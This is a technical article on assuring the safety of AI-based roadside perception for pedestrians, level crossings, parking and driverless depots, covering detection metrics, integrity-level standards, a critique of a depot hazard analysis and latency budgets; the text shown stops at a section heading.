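# Safety assurance of AI perception in transport infrastructure and the limits of performance monitoring

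## What roadside perception systems do, and what it means to assure them

Roadside perception systems detect, classify and track road users with cameras, thermal cameras, radars and lidars (which measure distance with laser pulses) fixed to infrastructure. These sensors stand on signal poles, beside motorways, at level crossings and along the routes that new cars take through factories. Their output goes to control rooms, warning signs, traffic signals and railway signalling, and in some car plants it steers vehicles with nobody inside. Assuring such a system means showing, with evidence, that it is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated operating conditions, which are the places, weather, speeds and road users its designers intended it for.

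Operators usually already have a good deal of evidence, such as frames processed per second, hours without a fault, the share of road users detected, and smoother traffic. How much of it is relevant to safety depends on what the system does with a detection and how detections go wrong.

### One pedestrian through the pipeline

A person who walks slowly may still be on a signalled crossing when the pedestrian phase ends. *No Pedestrian Left Behind* (Aly and ElAarag, 2026) describes a complete system for this case, tested only in simulation. A camera delivers 30 frames a second. A neural network, YOLOv12, draws a box around each person and assigns a class, such as an elderly pedestrian or a person with a disability. A tracker, ByteTrack, links the boxes from frame to frame. If a vulnerable pedestrian is on the crossing with less than four seconds left, the controller adds three seconds, at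 most twice.

A sensor first has to register the person. Geissler, Kohnert and Stolle (2018), in *Designing a Roadside Sensor Infrastructure to Support Automated Driving*, give three reasons an object can be missed: it is outside the field of view, it returns too weak a signal, or something else hides it. The second depends heavily on the type of sensor. Anowar (2026), in *An Integrated Roadside Sensing and Communication Framework for Vulnerable Road User Safety*, cites a field comparison at a junction in Colorado Springs where radar picked up vehicles at 400 metres but misclassified pedestrians and cyclists, who reflect little of the beam. Lidar and cameras did better on people, but at shorter range. Cameras work less well in glare and darkness, and lidar in rain and fog. Distance also makes people harder to detect. In Anowar's analysis of recordings from three German junctions, 83% of the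 boxes around pedestrians were small in the image.

The detector can miss a person, report one who is not there, put the bounding box in the wrong place or assign the wrong class. In Aly and ElAarag's design, misclassifying someone who should trigger an extension as an ordinary adult has the same effect as missing them, because the system does not extend the crossing phase for ordinary adults. Their network missed 26% of the labelled people in its benchmark images. In their simulation of 10,000 crossings, with an independent 26% chance of a miss in each frame, the share of pedestrians stranded when the phase expired fell from 9.1% under fixed timing to 2.6% with their system.

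That simulation assumes that misses are independent from one frame to the next, which favours the detector. Under that assumption, the chance of missing a pedestrian for ten consecutive frames, or a third of a second, is 0.26 to the tenth power, about 1.4 in a million. But a van blocking the camera causes a miss in every frame, as does a wheelchair that the network fails to recognise. If the detector failed throughout on the same 26% of people, and those people were no slower than anyone else, the stranding rate would be roughly 4.3%. This would still be an improvement on fixed timing, but a smaller one, and it would shrink further if the people the detector missed were also the slow ones.

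A tracker corrects some of these errors and introduces others. It can follow a road user through a brief occlusion by predicting the next position. But as Geissler and colleagues note, it confirms a new track only after several matching detections, which delays the first output, and it can merge two neighbouring road users into one track. Derq's *AI Pedestrian Detection for Real-Time Safety Intervention* (2026), a supplier's account of a pilot in Bellevue, Washington, describes similar problems in practice. A pedestrian's first few steps distorted the speed estimate, so the engineers had to ignore the initial acceleration and use a running average. One of the system's triggers is a walking speed below 2.5 feet per second, so an error in the estimate can lead to the wrong decision about the signal. The system also had to detect people entering in a group as separate individuals and count each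 of them only once.

Where several sensors cover the same road, a fusion step combines their results. *Cooperative RADAR Sensors for the Digital Test Field A9 (KoRA9)* (Kohnert, Stähler and colleagues, 2022) describes ten radars mounted on five poles beside the A9 motorway near Munich. One radar may detect the front of a lorry and another its rear, and the output then contains two vehicles unless the fusion step joins the detections. Neighbouring radars can also interfere with each other. In the project's simulations, this interference produced ghost targets, which looked most like real vehicles when the two radar signals were nearly identical.

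A detection still has to reach a vehicle or signal controller in time. Shi, Ling and colleagues (2024), in *Soar*, ran 18 sensor nodes on campus lampposts in Hong Kong for over two years, broadcasting detections and warnings to vehicles. Their network had a 96.1% success rate in delivering application data, so a correct warning could still be lost. The nodes also switch to a lighter neural network when computing power runs short, so detection quality may vary with load. Bellevue uses a simpler link, in which the perception system sends the signal controller an on/off input and the controller's own logic determines what happens next. City of Bellevue's *Real-Time Traffic Signal Safety Interventions in Bellevue* (2026) scores detection and activation separately, because a correctly detected person standing on the kerb can still trigger an unnecessary signal extension.

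### Learned and conventional detection

Some of the best-documented roadside systems use conventional radar or lidar processing and make little use of neural networks. The software for the A9 radars, for example, groups echoes that lie close together, then follows each group with a Kalman filter, which predicts the next position by assuming constant speed and corrects the prediction with the next measurement. Each track starts with an assumed direction of travel and an assumed speed of 80 km/h. An engineer can read these assumptions, work out when they fail (a wrong-way driver violates the assumed direction of travel) and test those cases.

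None of this guarantees good detection. In half an hour, one A9 radar recorded almost no objects in the third lane. Kohnert and colleagues expected less traffic there, but not this little, and they suspect an unfavourable angle of illumination as well as occlusion by other traffic.

A learned detector has no such list of assumptions. Its behaviour depends on numerical weights fitted to example images during training. Engineers normally verify a system by comparing it with its specification, but nobody can write a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like in pixels, across every posture, garment, mobility aid and kind of light. They use a set of labelled images instead, and that set can have gaps. Aly and ElAarag chose their dataset because better-known ones, including Caltech Pedestrians, have no labels for elderly people or wheelchair users. A detector could score well on those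 older sets without any separate figure for how well it detects wheelchair users.

The difference between conventional and learned detectors is easy to exaggerate. Conventional detectors also meet conditions their designers did not plan for. TransportXtra's *New level crossings ‘don’t work in snow’* (2018) describes obstacle detectors on British railways that could not distinguish roadside slush from a real obstacle. Occlusion, weak signals and slow track confirmation affect both kinds. With a learned detector, however, engineers must infer the weak points from tests, and no specification is complete enough to show when they have tested everything that matters.

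### What a fixed sensor changes

A camera on a car meets a new scene every second, while a camera on a pole has the same one for years. That is a considerable advantage, because engineers can study the site in advance. Geissler and colleagues work out the geometry for identical sensors in a row along one side of a road. If d is the spacing between sensors, s the distance from sensor to road edge and w the road width, the sensor range r must satisfy

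r ≥ √((d/2)² + (s + w)²).

For sensors 50 metres apart, half a metre from a 14-metre road, the formula gives a required range of about 29 metres. To keep every point within range of two sensors, in case one fails, the designer doubles the spacing d in the formula and gets about 52 metres. These are minimum ranges for an empty road, and the sensors' opening angle and orientation matter too. When the team added simulated traffic based on A9 counts, a well-chosen layout captured up to 99% of vehicles on a quiet Christmas Eve morning and 95% to 99% in ordinary Tuesday commuter traffic, where vehicles hide one another.

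The drawback of a constant view is that a badly covered motorway lane stays badly covered for every vehicle, every day, until somebody moves the sensor, whereas a car's blind spot moves with the car. Results from one site also generalise poorly to others. Across eight camera locations at the three German junctions, Anowar found a roughly tenfold variation in how often road users came close to one another in the image.

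Small risks per crossing also add up. ITS-NY's *Enhancing Pedestrian Safety Through Video Analytics & Connected ITS Technologies* (2026) describes a New York State pilot at a crossing near the Citi Field stadium, which about 420 pedestrians and cyclists use each day. That is about 153,000 crossings a year, so a failure with a one in 100,000 chance per crossing would occur there more than once a year on average.

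The people who depend on a fixed sensor also cannot tell whether it is working. When a car's camera fails, a dashboard message may alert the driver, but a driver approaching an unlit warning beacon cannot know whether the crossing is empty or the camera has failed.

### Informing, permitting and commanding

The same missed pedestrian can matter a little or a great deal, depending on what the output controls.

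When the video system in New York detects someone on the crossing, it switches on flashing beacons and a message sign for approaching drivers, who still have to act. Before the beacons were installed, staff sampled video by hand and found that only 9.8% of drivers yielded, so the benefit will depend on drivers at least as much as on the detector. The agency installed the warnings in May 2026 and planned the before-and-after study for July. Its baseline is 5,120 near misses in a year, counted by the same roadside computer that runs the detection. A pedestrian the computer fails to detect gets no warning, and any near miss involving them goes unrecorded. Roadside systems also commonly alert control rooms. On some motorways in England, radar alerts operators to stopped vehicles, a system covered in Highways Magazine's *Stopped vehicle detection hits target but 85% of testing data unusable*.

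A system with a permitting role changes who may move. Bellevue is trying five such uses at seven pilot junctions, and a missed detection is more dangerous in some than in others. One use extends the walk signal for people who cross slowly. If the detector misses a slow pedestrian, the signal keeps its ordinary timing, and the pedestrian is no worse off than before the pilot. Another use replaces the protected left-turn arrow with a flashing yellow one when it detects gaps in oncoming traffic, which lets drivers turn if the way is clear. If it misses an oncoming car, it could permit a turn that the protected phase would have prevented, and safety would then depend mainly on the driver seeing the car. The city reports that near misses involving pedestrians and other vulnerable road users fell by 51.5% with the walk extension and 42.9% with the dynamic ban on right turns at red. These results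 cover two weeks, and the city calls them preliminary.

Sydney has a related trial at Manly, where thermal cameras detect crowds coming off the ferries and the signals give longer or more frequent green phases in response. The NSW Government's *Wait less, walk safer* reports a 34% drop in people stepping out on the flashing red signal. That figure measures pedestrians' behaviour, but the plan for a second site, in Parramatta, includes testing the detectors' accuracy and reliability.

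A perception system's permission to proceed matters most at a railway. Professional Security describes British level crossings that use radar to detect vehicles and lidar to detect people caught between the barriers. If the scan finds the crossing clear, the signal clears for the train. If the system misses a person, little else protects them, because a train can seldom stop in time once its driver can see the obstruction.

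In the commanding role, the roadside system moves the car without a driver. BMW Group's *One million vehicles moved without drivers*, from October 2026, reports driverless movements of new cars at four plants, currently about 3,500 a day, with lidars along the route. Both the model of the surroundings and the movement planner are outside the car, as BMW Group explained when it extended the system beyond its first plant. The company treats the million movements as a demonstration of industrial maturity, and the number is strong evidence that the system works day after day. It would be more informative about safety if reported with counts of collisions, emergency stops and undetected people, and with how often anyone was in the way.

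One installation can have more than one role. UCLA's *Stopping road collisions before they happen*, published on 1 December 2026, announces a federally funded prototype that will warn road users and adjust signals in emergencies. It will be tested on a closed course before any real junction. Assurance therefore has to address each function separately, even where the functions share a camera.

### What the performance measures count

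Suppose a city reviews a month of independent video from one crossing, about 20,000 signal cycles, and compares it with the log of phase extensions. The video serves as ground truth, the record of what really happened. The numbers are invented.

| | Phase extended | Phase not extended | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian needed more time | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Nobody needed more time | 50 | 18,950 | 19,000 |

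The detection rate is the share of real events that the system detects, here 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. The false discovery rate is the share of alerts that correspond to nothing real, here 50 out of 950, or about 5%. People confuse the two rates, which have different denominators. Highways Magazine notes that the regulator for England's motorways had to correct a report that presented stopped-vehicle events as a subset of alerts. A missed event produces no alert, so alert data cannot give a detection rate without ground truth. Overall accuracy, the share of cycles handled correctly, is 99.25% in this example, largely because most cycles contained no event.

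Metric labels also need checking. The "detection rate" of 0.756 that Aly and ElAarag list is mean average precision, a benchmark score that combines missed and false detections over a range of confidence thresholds. The detection rate as defined here was 0.74.

Availability is the share of time a system runs without a recorded fault or outage. A camera with a dirty lens can be available all month while the 900 in the table falls towards 500. The Office of Rail and Road's *Fourth annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* (2026) sensibly puts detection performance and technology availability in separate annexes.

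Latency is the time from an event in the world to the system's usable output about it. Processing throughput is the number of sensor frames handled per second. High processing throughput doesn't guarantee low latency, since a system can deliver 30 results a second that each describe the road as it was half a second earlier. Traffic throughput is the number of vehicles served per hour. USDOT's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026) reports that an AI signal controller cut time spent in traffic by about 30%. This figure measures traffic flow and would not show whether the system had missed a pedestrian.

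All these measures describe observed behaviour, whereas a safety guarantee concerns failures that may be too rare to appear in a month of records, and the harm they cause. Even the failures in the table are hard to interpret, because the detection rate is 90% whether the 100 misses are scattered at random or are all wheelchair users at dusk. The consequences of a 90% rate also depend on the site. At the Bellevue crossings, one slow walker in ten would get the old signal timing, while at a level crossing with no other check, one obstruction in ten would go undetected with a train approaching. How rare misses must be depends on the hazard and on what other safeguards could prevent an injury after a miss. Safety standards grade this requirement in integrity levels.

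## From hazard analysis to a safety requirement for the sensors

Nobody can test a requirement that reads only "detect pedestrians", because it gives no place, time limit or acceptable number of misses. Many industries fill those gaps with IEC 61508, a general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable systems that carry out safety functions, or with a sector-specific version of it. The introductory *IEC61508 Guide* divides a requirement into the safety function, which is what the system must do, and the safety integrity, which is how likely the system must be to do it. The function comes from hazard analysis and the integrity from risk assessment. At a level crossing, the function might be to hold the railway signal at red while anyone is between the barriers. The integrity requirement would then limit how often the system may clear the signal while someone is still there.

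### Failure targets in IEC 61508

The standard defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with two failure bands. Which band applies depends on how often the function has to act. A guide from the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs puts the dividing line at one demand a year. A reference poster from the instrument maker PR electronics lists the bands as follows.

| Level | Probability of failing on demand (rare demands) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous demand) |
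|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

For rare demands, Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* gives the maximum average probability of failure on demand as h/d, where h is the tolerable rate of the harmful event and d is the rate of demands. Suppose that once every two years somebody gets stuck on a particular level crossing with a train due, and that the railway will tolerate one collision from a missed obstruction every 10,000 years. Then h/d is 0.0001 divided by 0.5, or 0.0002. The detector may fail on at most one demand in 5,000, which is SIL 3. A detector with a 90% detection rate fails on one demand in ten, which falls just short of SIL 1.

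Slow pedestrians appear at a busy signal far more often than once a year, so the hourly band applies. The invented city crossing in the previous section had 100 misses in a month, or about one every seven hours. If every miss were dangerous, this would far exceed the SIL 1 limit of one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. Where a miss leaves the signal with its ordinary timing, as with Bellevue's walk extension, the designers can argue that the detector performs no safety function and needs no SIL. They could not argue this for a detector that clears a train to proceed.

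A SIL also sets how rigorously a system must be developed, because failure rates don't account for every kind of fault. Engineers can estimate how often a power supply or memory chip will fail. Lundteigen (2026) points out in *Functional Safety*, a university text on IEC 61508, that they often cannot do the same for systematic faults, such as mistakes in the specification, design or software. The standard addresses these through requirements on methods, tools and people's competence. A detector that misses wheelchair users because its training images contained too few of them has a systematic fault, which no calculation from component failure rates will include.

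### The railway and road-vehicle standards

Railways have their own standards. EN 50126 sets out a life cycle in which the railway identifies hazards, sets a tolerable hourly rate for each, and divides that rate among the functions that could cause the hazard. These targets correspond to the same four SILs. EN 50129 covers electronic signalling systems and requires the supplier to present a safety case. There is therefore an established method for setting a failure target for an obstacle detector that helps clear a railway signal.

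Railway signalling is also the nearest precedent for roadside perception in general. Schönemann, Duschek and Winner (2019), in *Maneuver-based Adaptive Safety Zone for Infrastructure-Supported Automated Valet Parking*, point out that railways build safety mechanisms into the infrastructure to keep a train out of a section of track that another train occupies. They add that trains need longer stopping distances but face simpler situations, since control is mainly along one line. Another difference is that railways design trains and track equipment to work together so that the equipment reliably detects trains, whereas roadside sensors have to detect pedestrians, who are not designed to be detectable.

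ISO 26262 applies to electrical and electronic systems in series-production road vehicles. Its hazard analysis rates each hazardous event on three scales:

- Severity runs from S1, light or moderate injuries, to S3, life-threatening or fatal ones.
- Exposure runs from E1, a very rare situation, to E4, one that takes up more than a tenth of operating time.
- Controllability runs from C1, where almost everyone involved could avoid the harm, to C3, where fewer than nine in ten could.

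The standard combines the classes in a table, but adding their numbers gives the same result. A sum of seven gives automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) A, eight gives B, nine gives C and ten gives D. Anything lower is rated QM, meaning ordinary quality management is enough. Each scale also has a zero class for events that need no ASIL. A life-threatening event (S3) in an everyday situation (E4) that most people could avoid (C2) adds up to nine, so its safety goal is ASIL C.

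The analysis so far concerns malfunctions. A perception system can also cause harm while every component works as designed, and ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers that case under the name "safety of the intended functionality". *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) describes how the standard sorts driving scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Developers change the design to reduce the risk in known hazardous scenarios, and test widely to find hazardous ones they have not thought of. The British obstacle detectors that mistook slush for an obstruction were in a scenario of this sort, although their error was on the cautious side. ISO 21448 has no table of failure rates like the one for SILs, so developers have to set and justify their own criterion for acceptable risk.

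### What a roadside unit lacks

A roadside camera is neither a vehicle nor part of a train, so it needs a standard of its own or a general one. The 61508 Association's *What is IEC 61508?* lists sector standards for process plants, nuclear power, machinery, household controls and cars, but none for roadside equipment. The fallback is IEC 61508 itself, since one of its aims is to support development where no sector standard exists (IEC, 2026). It provides a method, but no agreed list of roadside hazards, tolerable rate for each, or test that a pedestrian detector has to pass.

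The automotive scales are also awkward to apply to equipment that serves many people, because someone has to decide whose exposure counts. An individual pedestrian may spend a few minutes a year on a given crossing, which would suggest low exposure, but the crossing may be in use for a large part of every day, which would suggest the highest class for the unit monitoring it. The choice can move the rating by up to three levels.

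How long a fault lasts also matters. If the detector near Citi Field in New York stopped recognising people and nobody noticed for a week, the fault would affect roughly 2,900 crossings, at 420 a day, but it would count as only one failure in an hourly failure rate. Road users usually cannot tell that a fixed sensor has failed, so a favourable controllability rating is hard to justify.

### Parking and marshalling

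Standards for automated parking have gone furthest towards a requirement for fixed sensors. ISO 23374-1, *Intelligent transport systems* (2023), covers systems that drive unoccupied cars around a parking facility. Its test scenes break "detect pedestrians" into specific cases that a system can pass or fail, including an infant lying near a ramp, an infant partly underneath a parked car, a child cutting across, and an adult who moves irregularly. However, ISO bases its requirements on the best technology available at publication, so they are a reasonable guide to what is achievable, which may be more or less than the risk at a given site requires. Passing a scene with an infant also shows that the system can detect the infant there, but gives little indication of how often it would fail to. The standard refers to IEC 61508 and ISO 21448 for development rigour.

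VDA, the German car industry association, fills in some of the integrity requirements in *Automated Valet Parking Systems*, a set of recommendations from March 2023 based on a draft of the ISO standard. The infrastructure follows IEC 61508, the car follows ISO 26262, and both follow ISO 21448. VDA assigns SIL 2 to the infrastructure's function of preventing collisions with people and ASIL B to the car's function of obeying the resulting limits on its movement, but presents these levels as guidelines. The car maker and the infrastructure provider must each carry out their own hazard analysis, compare the two and document any differences. They must also divide the permitted hourly rate of dangerous failures between them. If the limit were 10⁻⁶ and the car's share 4 × 10⁻⁷, the infrastructure would have 6 × 10⁻⁷ left for its sensors, computers and software together.

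Schönemann and colleagues argue that the sensors must establish whether an object exists and determine its class, position, orientation, size and speed, but only inside a zone derived from worst-case stopping distances. By VDA's figures, a car at the speed limit of 10 km/h travels 2.8 metres during the longest permitted reaction time of one second and another 1.5 metres while braking. VDA also asks for at least one metre of clearance to anyone in the direction of travel. The sensors therefore have to detect a stationary person anywhere in the car's path out to about 5.3 metres. The zone also has to extend to the sides, because someone walking at 1.4 metres a second covers about 2.5 metres before the car stops.

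The newest standard for marshalling, which moves vehicles around factories and depots, is SAE J3292, *Automated Vehicle Marshalling System* (2026). SAE published it on 13 April 2026, although some recent work still describes it as unfinished. It makes the infrastructure responsible for detecting objects and vulnerable road users, and defines the architecture, the performance requirements and two wireless messages, one sent by the infrastructure and one by the vehicle. It does not cover requirements related to ASILs, so a company can comply with J3292 and still have to work out for itself how reliable the sensing must be.

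### A depot worked through

Pandey, Stevens and Liu (2026), in *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System*, derive a safety requirement for the sensors from a hazard analysis of a parcel depot where delivery vans move between drop-off lanes, washing bays, chargers and loading docks with nobody inside. Lidars and cameras cover the whole floor, and a central computer sends each van a trajectory ten times a second. Each van also has its own short-range radar and camera, can brake in an emergency, and stops if communication fails. The function requirement for the infrastructure is to detect all vehicles and pedestrians "all the time", which no real system can do.

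The team looked for hazards by asking what would happen if each required function were lost, excessive, insufficient or intermittent. They identified eight, all ending in a collision with a pedestrian. Three begin in the van: loss of obstacle detection, loss of braking, and unintended acceleration. Two begin in the radio link, which can fail completely or deliver trajectories late. The remaining three are loss of detection by the infrastructure sensors, a faulty prediction that produces a wrong trajectory, and an emergency stop that is unavailable when someone needs it.

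They then considered two speed ranges, below 10 mph and from 10 to 25 mph, and two kinds of access. In a controlled depot, people cannot freely enter the areas where vans operate, while in an uncontrolled one they can walk anywhere. The analysis gives six safety goals, with ratings for three of the four combinations of speed and access.

| Safety goal | Below 10 mph, restricted access | 10–25 mph, restricted access | 10–25 mph, free access | Responsible |
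|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van detects obstacles independently | QM | QM | B | Van |
| Brakes work despite any single fault | QM | QM | B | Van |
| Speed and acceleration stay within limits | A | A | C | Van |
| Communication is robust and monitored | QM | QM | A | Both |
| Infrastructure sensing detects obstacles in the van's path | QM | A | C | Infrastructure |
| Emergency stop is always available | QM | A | C | Infrastructure |

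The rating for infrastructure sensing ranges from QM to ASIL C although the sensors and their task stay the same, because the consequences of a failure change. Pandey and colleagues do not publish the classes behind each rating, but one plausible set reproduces all three. With fast vans and people walking freely, the classes would be S3, E4 and C2, which add up to nine, or ASIL C. Restricting access so that people are rarely near a moving van lowers exposure to E2 and the sum to seven, which gives ASIL A. Slowing the vans as well lowers severity to S2 and the sum to six, which gives QM. Speed also affects how much the van can do alone. The team assumes that the van's own sensors reach 10 metres and that the van can stop within that distance only below 10 mph. Above that speed, if the infrastructure sensors fail, the van may detect a person too late.

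Pandey and colleagues conclude that depots should start with slow vans and restricted access, then move to harder conditions after validating the equipment. This is sensible, but several of the ratings need more support.

The stated reasons for the ASIL C ratings are life-threatening injuries at 25 mph, high exposure and low controllability. If all three were in the top class, they would sum to ten and the rating would be ASIL D, so at least one must be lower, but a reader cannot tell which. The 25 mph figure is puzzling because the depot's stated limit is 15 mph. It may be reasonable for the speed-limiting goal, which deals with vans that accelerate when they should not, but for the sensing goal it could exaggerate the severity of a collision at normal speeds.

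There is also no rating for slow vans among people who can walk freely, though many operators would probably like to run a yard that way. If S2 and C2 stay as in the example above and exposure returns to E4, the total is eight, or ASIL B. VDA's guideline for garages where cars mix with pedestrians similarly requires SIL 2 for collision prevention at only 10 km/h. The QM rating in the table therefore depends heavily on keeping people out. ISO's rules for garages without other users, as VDA reproduces them, require gates, barriers along the edge, and a means of stopping cars from setting off while anyone is in the drop-off or pick-up area. In a depot, drivers enter and leave those areas throughout the day. If QM is acceptable for the sensors because of the fence, there must also be evidence that the fence and the procedures at its openings work.

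The ratings for the van's obstacle detection and brakes are less convincing. Pandey and colleagues rate both no higher than ASIL B on the grounds that automatic emergency braking provides some controllability. But emergency braking needs a signal from the van's obstacle detection and working brakes, so it cannot compensate for the loss of either. If only the detection failed, the infrastructure could still command a stop, which might justify some reduction, but for a different reason from the one they give.

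The hazard list includes a total loss of infrastructure sensing, but not sensing that works normally and misses one person in dark overalls, even though "less than intended" was among the team's guide words. The analysis follows ISO 26262, while this hazard falls mainly under ISO 21448. None of the six goals mentions prediction, so no goal specifically covers a wrong prediction about where a pedestrian will walk.

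### Why an ASIL is not a detection rate

An ASIL C rating for infrastructure sensing determines how rigorously the developers must specify, build and test the function, and it sets a target for random hardware failures of below 10⁻⁷ per hour. It does not set the share of pedestrians that the sensors must detect. If the network from Aly and ElAarag's study, which missed 26% of labelled people, ran on a computer that met the hardware target, the computer would do the arithmetic correctly and the network would still miss 26% of them. Nor would a detector reach ASIL C just by finding 99.9% of people in a trial, because the trial would provide little evidence of what happens when a memory chip fails or a cable works loose. A QM rating does not imply a detection rate either, and a depot with that rating still needs one.

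To get a detection rate, an engineer has to start from the harm and work backwards. Suppose that people enter the path of a moving van twice an hour across a depot, and that the operator will tolerate one collision in 10 million hours. Suppose also that the van's own sensors miss one person in 100, and that one person in ten fails to step aside. If p is the chance that the infrastructure misses someone during an encounter, and all these failures are independent, then

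2 × p × 0.01 × 0.1 ≤ 10⁻⁷,

and p can be at most 5 × 10⁻⁵, or one miss in 20,000 encounters. These numbers are invented, but the structure is general. The required detection rate depends on how often people are in the way and on every other safeguard, none of which is a property of the detector.

The limit depends heavily on the assumption that the van's sensors and the infrastructure's fail independently. If the van's sensors miss a person in dark overalls or fog whenever the infrastructure's do, the factor of 0.01 disappears and the limit becomes one miss in 2 million. A miss here is a whole encounter in which the system fails to see the person in time to stop. A benchmark score per image would have to be converted to a rate per encounter, and the conversion depends on how strongly misses in successive frames are correlated.

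### A trained network under rules for specified software

IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 call for each written requirement to be traceable through the design to the code, and to be tested. Much of a perception system can meet this. Engineers can specify and verify the camera interface, the memory protection, the program that performs the network's calculations, and a check that the network's weights have not changed since approval.

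The difficulty is that no written requirement specifies the network's weights. Measuring test coverage does not help much either. ISO 26262 recommends measuring how much of a program's code the tests have run, but a typical detection network performs the same calculations on every image, so one photograph of an empty road may run nearly all of the code. Code coverage would not reveal the problems that Patel and colleagues describe. A network may react unpredictably to something new or give inconsistent results on similar inputs, and its training data may be biased or incomplete.

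Lundteigen recounts similar doubts in the 1980s, when programmable controllers arrived and many engineers questioned whether to trust them with safety functions. Relay circuits were easier to understand and check, while software faults could stay hidden until some unusual condition triggered them. The industry's work on those doubts led to IEC 61508 in 1998, and programmable safety systems are now routine. Learned detectors could follow a similar path, but the solution for software relied on disciplined specification, which learned detectors lack.

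The next edition of IEC 61508 is unlikely to settle this. Voting on its first part closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* lists early 2027 as the expected publication date. Until then, the 2010 edition applies. IEC's summary of the changes mentions a clarification on artificial intelligence but describes little beyond hazard analysis and references to outside guidance. According to the summary, the new edition will also distinguish more clearly between the SIL a function requires and the systematic capability its design achieves. For a learned detector, a hazard analysis can easily require SIL 2 when nobody has an accepted way to show that the network reaches it. The automotive industry has a similar gap. SAE's *Verification and Validation of AI/ML-Based Systems in Ground Vehicles* (2026) is an information report with no mandatory requirements.

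Designers can partly avoid the problem by assigning the integrity requirement to a simpler component. In a depot or garage, a lidar check could stop the vehicle whenever an object above a certain size is in its path, without identifying the object. Engineers can specify that check geometrically and test it against the specification. The learned network would then handle classification and prediction, which make the driving smoother. ISO 26262 permits a split in which one element carries the whole ASIL and the other is developed to QM, provided the two are sufficiently independent.

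The simpler check can also miss obstacles. VDA warns that a parking system may not register chains or ropes, and an infant lying on the floor is much harder to separate from the ground than a standing adult. The check will also stop for harmless things, like the level-crossing detectors in the slush. A depot can usually accept those stops because a stationary van is safe there. On a motorway, stopping traffic creates a new hazard, so the roadside system has to distinguish a broken-down car from a slow queue, which a check for occupied space alone cannot do.

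## Processing speed, delay and deadlines

In the depot calculation, a detection that comes too late to stop the van counts as a miss. Detections can be late even at a high frame rate, because a system can work on several frames at once. If each frame passes through five stages of 33 milliseconds, the system delivers 30 results a second, but each result is 165 milliseconds old. A sixth stage would lengthen the delay without changing the throughput.

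A queue can make the delay much worse. Suppose the camera delivers a frame every 33.3 milliseconds and the neural network takes 34 to process it. Each frame then waits two-thirds of a millisecond longer than the one before. If nothing clears the backlog, the output is 1.2 seconds old after a minute, even though the system still processes 29.4 frames a second. Designers avoid this by discarding old work. Shi and colleagues' lamppost nodes in Hong Kong, for example, drop any job that is already past its deadline. This stops delay from building up, but leaves a gap where the late result would have been.

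### A delay budget

A delay budget lists every step between an event and the physical response to it, and gives each step a share of the available time. The example below uses invented numbers for a 30-frame-a-second camera system that stops a driverless van when somebody steps into its path.

| Step | Typical delay (ms) | Slow case (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the next frame, exposure and readout | 30 | 55 |
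| Queueing | 0 | 33 |
| Inference (running the neural network) | 25 | 60 |
| Confirming the track | 67 | 133 |
| Fusion with other sensors | 50 | 100 |
| Deciding to stop | 40 | 60 |
| Radio | 30 | 200 |
| Vehicle's response before full braking | 100 | 250 |
| Total | 342 | 891 |

The first step includes a wait because a person who walks out just after one exposure does not appear until the next. Exposures also take longer in poor light. A tracker that requires three detections in a row adds two frame intervals, and a single missed detection can restart the count. If fusion runs ten times a second, a detection that arrives just too late for one cycle is delayed 100 milliseconds until the next.

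Inference accounts for only 25 of the 342 milliseconds. Doubling the frame rate to 60 frames per second would save about 40 milliseconds, mostly in confirming the track, but only if the computer could process frames that fast.

Published latencies often cover only some of these steps. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?*, tested a roadside lidar unit that takes control of a small car at a campus junction. Their headline figure is a decision latency of 42 milliseconds, but their full breakdown adds 28.8 for perception, 8.5 for the radio link and about 100 for the car to respond, for a total of roughly 180 milliseconds. This total excludes the time needed to set up the Wi-Fi connection, during which the car's own system continues to drive.

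The omission can be larger in remote driving, where most studies measure only the delay between the camera and the operator's screen. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) reports an average total delay of about 500 milliseconds over commercial 4G and 5G networks. Up to 60% of that total was outside the camera-to-screen delay.

### From delay to stopping distance

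The distance a vehicle needs to stop is

d = v·t + v²/(2a),

where v is its speed, t the total delay before it brakes and a its deceleration. *LAST-V2X* (2026), a study of how communication failures affect warning systems, uses the same formula to decide when a simulated car must react to a signal. The first term is the distance covered during the delay and the second is the braking distance.

Pandey and colleagues require each depot van to stop if contact with the infrastructure is lost or delayed by more than 3 seconds. They justify the limit by stating that a van at 15 mph covers 10 metres in that time, which is the assumed range of its own sensors. This is an arithmetical error, because at 15 mph, or 6.7 metres a second, the van covers about 20 metres. It then needs another 5.6 metres to stop at a deceleration of 4 m/s². At about 7.5 mph the van would cover 10 metres in 3 seconds, but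 it would still have no room to brake within its sensor range.

During those 3 seconds, the van's own radar and camera still cover the 10 metres ahead. But if braking takes 5.6 of those metres, the van travels the remaining 4.4 in about 0.65 seconds, and its sensors, computer and brakes must all respond within that time. At 10 mph they would have 1.7 seconds. At 25 mph, the top of the range in the hazard analysis, braking alone would take 15.6 metres, so the van could not stop within its sensor range.

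The time-out seems intended to make a van that loses contact stop within the stretch its sensors could see when the last message arrived. A 3-second limit achieves this only below about 6.6 mph. At 15 mph, the time-out and the brakes' response must together fit into the 0.65 seconds. VDA's parking guideline assumes that brakes take 250 milliseconds to reach full force, which would leave 0.4 seconds for the time-out. Since the infrastructure sends ten trajectories a second, the van could still lose three in a row without stopping.

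The same limit shows why the slow column of the delay budget matters. If somebody steps out 10 metres ahead of a van travelling at 15 mph, the van stops after 7.9 metres with the typical delay of 342 milliseconds. With the slow delay of 891 milliseconds, it needs 11.6 metres to stop and is still moving at about 8 mph when it reaches the person.

### Why some frames take much longer

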